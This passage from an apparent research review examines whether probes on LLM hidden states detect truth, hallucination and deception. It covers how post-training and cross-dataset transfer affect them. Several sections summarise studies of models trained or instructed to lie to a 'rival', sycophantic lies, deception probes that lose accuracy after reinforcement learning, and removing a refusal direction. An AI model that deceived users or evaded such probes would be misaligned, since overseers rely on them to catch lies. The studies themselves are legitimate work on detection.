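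A comparison of three readings with one is uneven, so the table also includes the entropy of the full hidden state alone. The AUROCs come from linear classifiers. They appear to cover only Llama-3-8B, since the entropy scores match that model's results and not those of the study's other two models.

| Dataset | Divergence from last layer | Entropy, hidden state only | Entropy, all three readings |
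|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Disagreement between layers therefore contains information about errors, even in a model family where DoLa barely helps. But entropy within layers is more informative on three of the four datasets, and adding the divergences to the three entropy readings raised the AUROC by at most 0.002. Adding disagreement between the attention and feed-forward outputs of the same layer also made almost no difference. As with van Dijk's attention detector, the trained classifier's results don't show whether wrong answers involve more or less disagreement.

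On two of the datasets, the middle layers may hardly matter. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the last layer alone had an AUROC of 0.83, and using all 32 layers raised it only to 0.84. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.86 to 0.87. The last layer's entropy is the uncertainty of the model's output, so most of this signal was available without looking inside the model. The earlier layers contributed more on HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, where a single layer reached at most 0.75.

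The most informative layer also varied by family. On HaluEval it was layer 10 in Llama-3-8B, layer 21 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 1 in Gemma-2-9B, counting from zero. A prediction read from Gemma's second layer is unlikely to reflect recalled facts, so its entropy may instead depend on some feature of the wording.

Yang and colleagues also reran the ICR Probe, which had done poorly in Li and colleagues' comparison. They kept the original classifier design and training procedure. On Llama-3-8B, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.77 on HaluEval, 0.79 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on TriviaQA, all within about 0.01 of the original results. This makes it more likely that the probe did poorly earlier because Li and colleagues changed the training, rather than because of the signature itself.

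### Disagreement among the middle layers

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, measured disagreement between layers without the logit lens. They averaged a phrase's hidden states at each layer and compared these averages using one minus the cosine similarity. They tested the layers in the middle third of the network, because earlier research had located factual recall there. One version compares each of these layers with the next, and the other compares each with the network's last layer.

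When the model is unsure how to continue, their method generates several candidate phrases and picks the one with the highest score:

score = log p × (1 + α × disagreement)

If α is 1, a phrase with a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores −2.6. A slightly less probable phrase, with −2.2 and 0.1, scores −2.42 and ranks higher.

On TruthfulQA, both versions raised MC1 by 3 to 7 percentage points in all five models tested, which came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. MC2 fell by 1 to 10 points in all five. Changing the weight α from 1 to 6 hardly affected MC1, which would be surprising if the disagreement penalty caused the gain.

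The written answers are a better test because Subbalakshmi and colleagues also ran the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with α set to zero, which removes the penalty for disagreement from the score. The share of truthful answers rose from 66% to 76% without the penalty and to 80% with it, so most of the improvement came from choosing between phrases instead of single words. The penalty contributed more to the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, which rose from 38% to 42% without it and to 50% with it. On the three Qwen2.5 models, the full method changed the combined measure by between −3.5 and +2.2 points, so this gain doesn't clearly carry over to another family.

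The evidence for using only the middle layers comes from the same Llama model. Measuring disagreement across all layers gave a combined score of 43%, barely better than leaving disagreement out, while measuring it across layers 10 to 21 gave 48%. Narrower ranges within those layers gave 45% to 46%. Subbalakshmi and colleagues compared the ranges on TruthfulQA itself, so the best range's advantage may be partly luck.

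They also tested whether their scores separate true answers from false ones, again on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was highly significant on TruthfulQA and on 100 dialogue summaries. But these scores combine disagreement with the probability of the answer, and probability alone often separates right answers from wrong ones. Without a comparison against probability alone, the test can't show that disagreement among the middle layers detects anything.

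## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

When a signature fails on a model from another family, the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining text or the size. A base model and its post-trained version share all of these, so any difference between them must come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted them. A researcher can also apply the base model's probe, unchanged, to the post-trained version.

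We still need to check separately whether a newly trained probe can read truth after post-training, whether a probe trained before post-training still works, and whether the signature agrees with the model's answers.

### Is truth still readable?

Wu and Wei trained new last-token probes on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, using the same statements and prompt format as for the base models. Its developers had released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, as well as the final model. The table gives probe error (1 minus AUROC).

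| Model | Labels | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1 million | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1 million | 0.072 | 0.062 |

With a million labels, the three post-trained checkpoints of each size are within 0.002 of each other, so supervised fine-tuning had already produced the gain. This gain is slightly smaller than the gain from doubling the model's size. Post-training reduces the error by a quarter to a third with 1,000 labels, compared with 14% with a million. The base model probably already contained most of the information, and post-training made it easier to find from a few examples.

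Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern. With 100,000 labels, probes on the Instruct version had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of probes on the base model at all seven sizes. According to the fitted curves, a probe on the 7B base model needs about 100 labels to get halfway from guessing to its error floor, while a probe on the Instruct version needs about six. The figure of six is an extrapolation, because the smallest training set had 32 labels.

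Part of this gain may come from the test format. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of a statement presented as a user's message. Working out by that point whether the claim needs correcting is more useful for a model trained to reply to users than for a base model.

Two other models, the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, did not improve. Their errors were 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that the Qwen3.5 base curve predicts for that size. But Wu and Wei fitted that curve to models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, and a gap of 0.005 is well within the usual error of such a prediction.

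### Does the base model's probe still work?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this directly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model four labelled examples, two true and two false, followed by a statement to classify as "TRUE" or "FALSE". Their truth direction is a difference of means, like Marks and Tegmark's, taken at the last token of the prompt. They derived it from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies for Llama, in per cent, where "SFT" is a version with supervised fine-tuning only:

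| Test statements | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
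| General facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On average, the base model's probe did slightly better on the Instruct model than the Instruct model's own probe did (93.2% against 92.7%). Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Mistral. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained models' hidden states changed their answers about as effectively as adding their own direction.

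In the cities row, the same base probe scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. Since the probe didn't change, post-training must have moved the hidden states to where it classifies them better. That fits the lower errors Wu and Wei found.

The direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over, even though the two models are closely related. Du and colleagues found that removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's version cut them only to 95%. Adding the base direction did, however, make the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

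Hidden states copied from the base model into a post-trained model nearly always had the expected effect on its true-or-false answer, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. Their conclusion is consistent with work that traces neurons linked to hallucination back to the base model. However, chat models seem to represent sycophantic lies differently from base models.

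However, this may not be a truth direction. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". If it usually answers correctly, a direction for "this statement is true" and a direction for "the next word is TRUE" fit the data equally well. The transfer results show that post-training preserves at least one of these directions, but not which.

### Matching models on behaviour

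*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the model's answer sometimes has to differ from the truth. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the secret number and the rival the other one. Some versions of the models were trained to do this, while others followed an instruction in the prompt.

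Jayabahu trained truth probes on the ally trials and tested them on the rival trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.000 for the version trained to deceive and between 0.985 and 0.998 for the version instructed to deceive. These results may not be enough to conclude that training a model to deceive reverses its internal truth signal while instructing it to deceive leaves the signal unchanged.

But the two versions also behaved differently. The instructed version lied to rivals in only 73.5% of trials and answered allies correctly in 90.2%. Jayabahu therefore looked for pairs in which both versions played perfectly, and found eight, all from Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In all eight, the AUROC was 0.000 for both the trained and the instructed version.

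A second apparent difference also disappeared. Copying a middle-layer hidden state from an ally trial into a rival trial had flipped the answer in at least 99% of trials for the trained Llama, but in only 50% to 61% for the instructed one. In the matched Gemma and Qwen pairs, it flipped the answer in 95.5% to 100% of trials for both versions. One remaining difference was that, three tokens before the answer, the probe's scores were less reversed in the trained versions, by 0.12 on average.

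None of the matched pairs came from Llama, so the comparison changed the model family as well as the behaviour. Trained and instructed deception might still differ inside Llama. Jayabahu calls the result a failure to reproduce the difference and does not claim that the two kinds of deception are equivalent.

A model may also still represent the truth when a probe's AUROC is 0.000. On ally trials, the secret number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on these trials could be tracking either one. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the answer will rank every trial backwards. In a trained Gemma model, a probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while one fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt states the secret number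 and the probe may just be picking up a copy of it.

Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each condition can change the results even when the model's weights stay the same, which is a hazard for any before-and-after comparison. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and varied only the wording of the instruction. When each of 14 wordings got its own newly trained probe, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe for all 14, it ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

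If those had been two checkpoints instead of two wordings, a researcher who only refitted probes could easily have blamed the training. But keeping the old probe isn't always right. When Jayabahu moved probes to a task where the model had to infer the number, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both old and new probes, which makes it easier to tell a change in the probe from a change in the model.

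### Confident errors after post-training

A signature can also stop matching the output because the output changes. Huang, Li and colleagues (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 trivia questions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

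| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The exact multiples are unreliable because the study's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, one table shows a 35-fold increase in confident errors and another shows a 10-fold increase. Accuracy falls after post-training in one table and rises in another. But all of the tables show a large increase in confident errors.

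Some of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models bare questions without that format, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. This comparison is not fully matched either, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none.

In one series of Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference tuning and 852 after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the model's prediction for the first answer token fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9. A warning threshold set on the base model's entropy would therefore flag far fewer answers from the final model, even if its wrong answers still had higher entropy than its right ones.

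Measures that rely on varied answers can also miss errors that a model repeats. When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors, the models consistently repeated 68% of them. They report an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Among confident answers from post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, a simpler measure of agreement between samples scored 0.54 and 0.52.

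These scores are low partly because the test includes only confident answers, which removes most of the variation that such a measure depends on. EigenScore, for example, scored much higher when Jalilifard and colleagues tested it on all the answers of post-trained models such as Phi-4.

What happens inside the model changes less than the output does. Using the logit lens, Huang and colleagues found the layer after which the top prediction for an answer's first token stopped changing. These are the averages for confident answers:

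| Model | Layers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 32 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 36 | 35.4 | 35.3 |

In Mistral, wrong answers settle about a layer later than correct ones both before and after post-training, which agrees with the weak tendency Kim and colleagues found. In Qwen, the gap is half a layer in the base model and disappears after post-training, but the base model supplied only 50 wrong answers, so its gap may be noise. As a detector of wrong answers in the post-trained models, the settling layer had an AUROC of 0.61 on Mistral and 0.50 on Qwen.

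Trained probes did better than untrained measures. On 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong confident answers, a probe at layer 31 of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.81 before ten rounds of preference tuning and 0.80 after. The best untrained measure Huang and colleagues tried, the entropy of the post-trained model's final prediction, reached 0.69 on a smaller set of confident answers. The hidden states therefore seem to hold information about errors that is missing from the model's stated confidence. The 0.81 is hard to interpret, though, because the study labels it as the base model's result, and that model made only 97 confident errors, so it can't have produced the 2,000 wrong answers.

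#### Contrasting layers to correct confident errors

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct confident errors by contrasting layers, as DoLa does. They subtracted a fraction α of an earlier layer's scores from the last layer's. They tested 24 combinations of model, layer, scaling and α on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers per model. A setting could count as a success only if it kept at least 97% of the right answers.

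The best settings that met this condition corrected about four more answers than they made wrong. Contrasting with layer 20 of Mistral-7B corrected 22 wrong answers but made 16 right answers wrong. For Qwen3-8B, subtracting a fifth of the raw scores of layer 35, the second-to-last layer, left only 1% of the right answers correct.

This result adds to the evidence that DoLa's original gains don't carry over to newer models, but the test isn't an exact replication, because it used one fixed layer instead of choosing one for each word. The base models also made fewer than the 200 confident errors needed from each, so the test can't show that post-training makes the contrast fail.

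### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Many current models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The most direct evidence on truth probes in such a model comes from OLMo-3 32B Think, the final 32B model in Wu and Wei's comparison. The probe's low error shows that truth is still readable in this model, but the probe was applied to a short statement before the model had written any reasoning. The result doesn't show whether truth stays readable halfway through a long chain of reasoning, where the model may try out several false claims.

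Results for deception probes are less reassuring. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), which followed four models through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probes kept working within the coding domain. Outside it, their average AUROC fell to 0.376, with wide variation (standard deviation 0.261), although nothing in the training rewarded the models for evading them. These probes look for deception rather than false statements, and by Jayabahu's argument a score below 0.5 doesn't show that the information is lost.

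Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, studied the direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. This direction does not track whether a statement is true. Probes trained separately at each stage distinguished the two groups perfectly, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

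It isn't clear how much of this came from the model's own representation of the difference. A classifier that used only the words in the questions had an AUROC of 0.991, so there were many easy ways to tell the groups apart, and two probes could rely on different ones. A cosine of 0.45 is also much higher than chance, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The old direction might therefore still have sorted most of the questions correctly.

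## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Held-out items from a probe's own dataset share that dataset's quirks, so transfer to a different dataset is the main test of whether a model has a general truth signal. A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may have no shared signal, or the probe may have missed it because another direction classified the training set just as well.

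A small example shows how a probe can miss a signal that two datasets share. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second measures how common the wording is. In dataset A, the second number is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, while in dataset B the signs are reversed. A probe that uses the difference of means on A as its direction, (2, 6), relies mostly on wording. On B, it gives true statements a score of 2 − 18 = −16 and false ones +16. The AUROC is 0, even though the first number alone would classify both datasets perfectly. If we pool the datasets in equal numbers, the wording differences cancel out and the difference of means is (2, 0).

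Real datasets contain reversals like this. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but it pairs two names that often occur together. A researcher commenting on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reported that the correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words.

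The post describes about 1,400 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, covering 18 datasets, eight methods and ten layers. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of the probes achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because if the best probe is right 62.5% of the time on a two-way choice, random guessing achieves 80% of its accuracy.

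### Are the directions orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that there is no shared signal across tasks. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini answer questions from seven datasets, which cover general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Another language model graded the answers, and they trained probes to predict the grade from the answering model's activations at the end of each answer. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but AUROC dropped sharply for most other pairs of datasets.

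For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes trained on TriviaQA and NQ, two of the general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of those numbers.

This evidence doesn't establish that the directions are orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, much smaller than the nearly 90 degrees between random directions. Sparse probes can also understate what two tasks share. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe keeps one of them somewhat arbitrarily, so two probes can use different numbers to detect the same signal.

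They also point out that adding the seven probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, and they reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But seven identical probes would also pass this test, because their sum would point in the same direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* identifies a more basic problem with cosine similarity, which is that it treats all dimensions alike, even those in which the test data barely vary. The study instead weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

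weighted cosine = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 in the test data, the second has a variance of 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 0.975/1.025 = 0.95. The two probes then rank the test items in almost the same order, even though their directions are nearly opposite by ordinary cosine.

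In Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including some that transferred almost perfectly. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Across all pairs, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, and the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

The 98% is only weakly informative, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Still, the comparison shows that a low ordinary cosine can't establish that two tasks have separate signals. The failed transfers in Azizian and colleagues' study are better evidence of separate signals than the angles are.

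### Changing the instruction, the wording or the difficulty

Poulis and colleagues kept the statements the same and changed the instruction. They gave each statement to two Llama and two Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters), either on its own or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". On simple statements about cities, the truth direction found with the instruction was almost orthogonal to the one found without it. Directions found with differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

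Probes trained without the instruction did much worse when tested with it. The drop appeared at certain layers for plain and negated statements, and more consistently for statements that involve counting. Near-orthogonality alone did not imply this drop because, by the cosine argument above, near-orthogonal directions could still rank statements similarly.

One possible reason is that the model is about to reply after "Answer:", so a probe there may detect the coming "yes" or "no" rather than whether the statement is true. The same ambiguity affects Du and colleagues' results. It would also explain why instructions improved some transfers. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to facts about cities without an instruction, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when an instruction was included.

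Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer, so length may have contributed to the failure.

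In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, negation reversed how a probe ranked true and false statements. The probe, trained on plain statements about cities, was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, it transferred well to the negated versions.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that whether probes trained on affirmative statements work on the negated versions depends on the model. Of six topics, the probes succeeded on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its Instruct version. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so these counts are a weak measure of how well the probes worked.

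The choice of layer may explain some of these differences. The study used one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues report that at layer 12, about equal shares of the truth-related variation are explained by a direction that reverses with "not" and one that does not reverse. Llama-3.1-8B might have passed the test on more topics if the study had used a layer a few layers later.

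The same study found transfer from simple statements to question answering. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. That is hard to explain if every dataset has its own truth direction. Filtering the model's TriviaQA answers with such a probe raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 55% to 64%. The published percentages imply that the filter kept 93% of the right answers but removed only 35% of the wrong ones.

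*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found large differences between families. The study transferred correctness probes among three datasets and measured how far their accuracy exceeded a baseline of always choosing the more common label. Probes on a Llama model kept 81% of this margin on new datasets. The retained share was −14% for a Qwen model and −54% for a Gemma model, so their transferred probes did worse than that baseline. Some of these losses could come from a shift in the probes' scores, which can lower accuracy even when a probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones.

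### Transfer between languages

Translating a dataset changes the wording but keeps the facts. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic, and on HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o graded the models' answers. The detector is a small neural network that uses token probabilities and measures of how much the hidden states and attention change between layers. The table gives AUROCs on the two Arabic datasets.

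| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on itself | Arabic TruthfulQA, trained on English | HalluScore, trained on itself | HalluScore, trained on Arabic TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
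| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

A detector trained on English and tested on Arabic lost no performance on Phi-4-mini but fell below chance on SILMA, an Arabic-focused model. On Aya, the loss relative to a detector trained on the target language was 3 points from English to Arabic and 26 points from Arabic to English. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features of each language separately, using the test items themselves, which gave the detector some help in adapting.

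On HalluScore, detectors trained on the other Arabic dataset beat those trained on HalluScore itself in four of the six models. Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore's harder questions make it a noisier training set. A simpler explanation is that it has very few right answers. The published F1 scores are consistent with a test set in which 9 of Phi-4-mini's 206 answers were right, 16 of SILMA's and 12 of Aya's. With nine right answers, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.1, so Phi-4-mini's rise from 0.57 to 0.72 may be partly chance.

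### Where transfer among types of truth breaks down

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that both sides are partly right, because a model has some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. Its probes transferred among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They also worked on some benchmarks of deliberate deception, but failed on two datasets, where they scored only about 0.55.

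One of these datasets contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions, then asked each one again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a lie. In the matching honest case, the user favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers.

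In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because the user expects a false one. A probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. The score of 0.55 is close to neither, which suggests that the prompt disrupts what the probe measures. A probe trained on this dataset instead scored about 0.28 when tested on ordinary truth.

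Sycophantic lies were easier to detect in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The researchers conclude that post-training moves the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. In two Qwen2.5 models, though, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily. New probes were also trained for each model, so some of the difference could come from which direction each probe learned.

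*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer. In twelve models, the attention heads that responded most to false statements were largely the same ones that responded to a user's mistaken opinion, with a median overlap of 67%. Probes built from differences of means transferred between the two tasks with an AUROC of 0.83 on Gemma.

But the two studies measure different things. Pandey compares prompts in which the user's opinion is right with prompts in which it is wrong, before the model replies, which is close to judging a supplied statement. The spectrum study tests whether the model's own reply differs from its earlier answer. A model could represent the user's mistake clearly without representing its own agreement as false.

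### What does joint training find?

In the spectrum study, one probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. The researchers take this as evidence of a general truth direction, but a joint probe could also succeed by combining several unrelated quirks of individual domains.

Suppose a model has no truth signal and its hidden states have four numbers. In dataset 1, the first number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the rest are 0. Datasets 2 and 3 follow the same pattern with the second and third numbers, respectively. The direction (1, 1, 1, 0) classifies all three datasets perfectly, although a different number separates true from false in each. In a fourth dataset, where only the fourth number differs between true and false statements, every statement scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

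The spectrum study tested its joint probe on new items from the domains it was trained on, so its results can't rule this out. A direction that tracks only truth also couldn't fit the study's labels, because a true statement is labeled honest in most of the datasets but a lie when it follows the instruction to pretend. The probe must therefore combine truth with something about the situation.

To show that general and specific directions coexist, the researchers repeatedly trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of items correctly, depending on the domain, and later ones also worked across domains. After the researchers removed the general directions, new single-domain probes still worked on their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere, which is good evidence for specific directions. The general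 directions could still be combinations of specific ones. The researchers suggest this because adding a general direction to Llama-8B's activations slightly reduced its preference for right answers, while adding most specific directions increased it.

Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a better test. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 49 datasets in 17 tasks. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% on eight others. A probe trained on many datasets was about 70% accurate on tasks left out of its training. About ten examples per dataset were enough for good results, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

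Testing a probe on a held-out dataset rules out only reliance on quirks that the dataset doesn't share with the training data. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many datasets that had only correct answers, including TriviaQA. A probe that had learned to recognise GPT-4's style could therefore transfer between these datasets without detecting truth.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared training on TruthfulQA alone with training on three datasets, always leaving out the one they tested. These AUROCs are averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, with supplied answers:

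| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The gains are large in the five newer models and small in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues say they can't tell whether size or post-training explains the difference, because all their models below 1 billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned.

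Similarity between datasets may explain part of the improvement. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both consist of questions with right and wrong options, and when one is the target, the other is in the training set. FEVER is a harder test because it consists of claims to verify. The averages and the separate gains on SciQ and CommonsenseQA imply that AUROC on FEVER rose by about 49 points for Mistral-7B and 15 for Qwen2-7B, but fell by about 2 for Llama-3.2-3B. To separate the effect of varied training data from that of similarity, researchers would need to compare the joint probe with the best single-dataset probe for each target, not just the TruthfulQA probe.

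Cho and colleagues also left HaluEval out of these averages because its format is so different, but a general truth signal should work on unfamiliar formats too. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99.

Probes can transfer poorly to a new dataset even when their training data included the same format. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries based on source documents, and tested them on HaluEval. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

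Joint training has been less successful at predicting errors in a model's own answers. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their datasets and tested them on the seventh, where they performed much worse than a probe trained on that dataset. A more flexible detector, which chose among 16 small networks, did no better. With the default threshold, the joint probes classified an average of 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones as correct. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports similar limits for Azaria and Mitchell's probe on Llama-3.1-8B. When the probe was trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, its score (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) ranged from 74% on TriviaQA to 56% on MMLU.

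Probes transfer more easily between closely related tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's eventual answer will be correct transferred well in both directions between GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder OlympiadBench. Wrong answers to maths problems often come from faulty reasoning, whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question may come from a fact the model never learned. There is no obvious reason to expect a probe that predicts one kind of error to predict the other, even in a model that represents the truth of simple statements along a single direction.

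## Controls that separate a mechanism from a dataset artefact

A probe can transfer to a new dataset without detecting truth, because the two datasets may share a quirk, such as GPT-4's writing style. Controls can rule out particular quirks. Some remove the quirk from the data, and others measure how well a classifier performs using only the quirk.

### Negated statements

In many datasets of true and false statements, the true statements are also more probable text. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement, at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore appear to detect truth on both datasets. It would fail on negated statements, where the correlations are negative, as in the earlier Beijing example.

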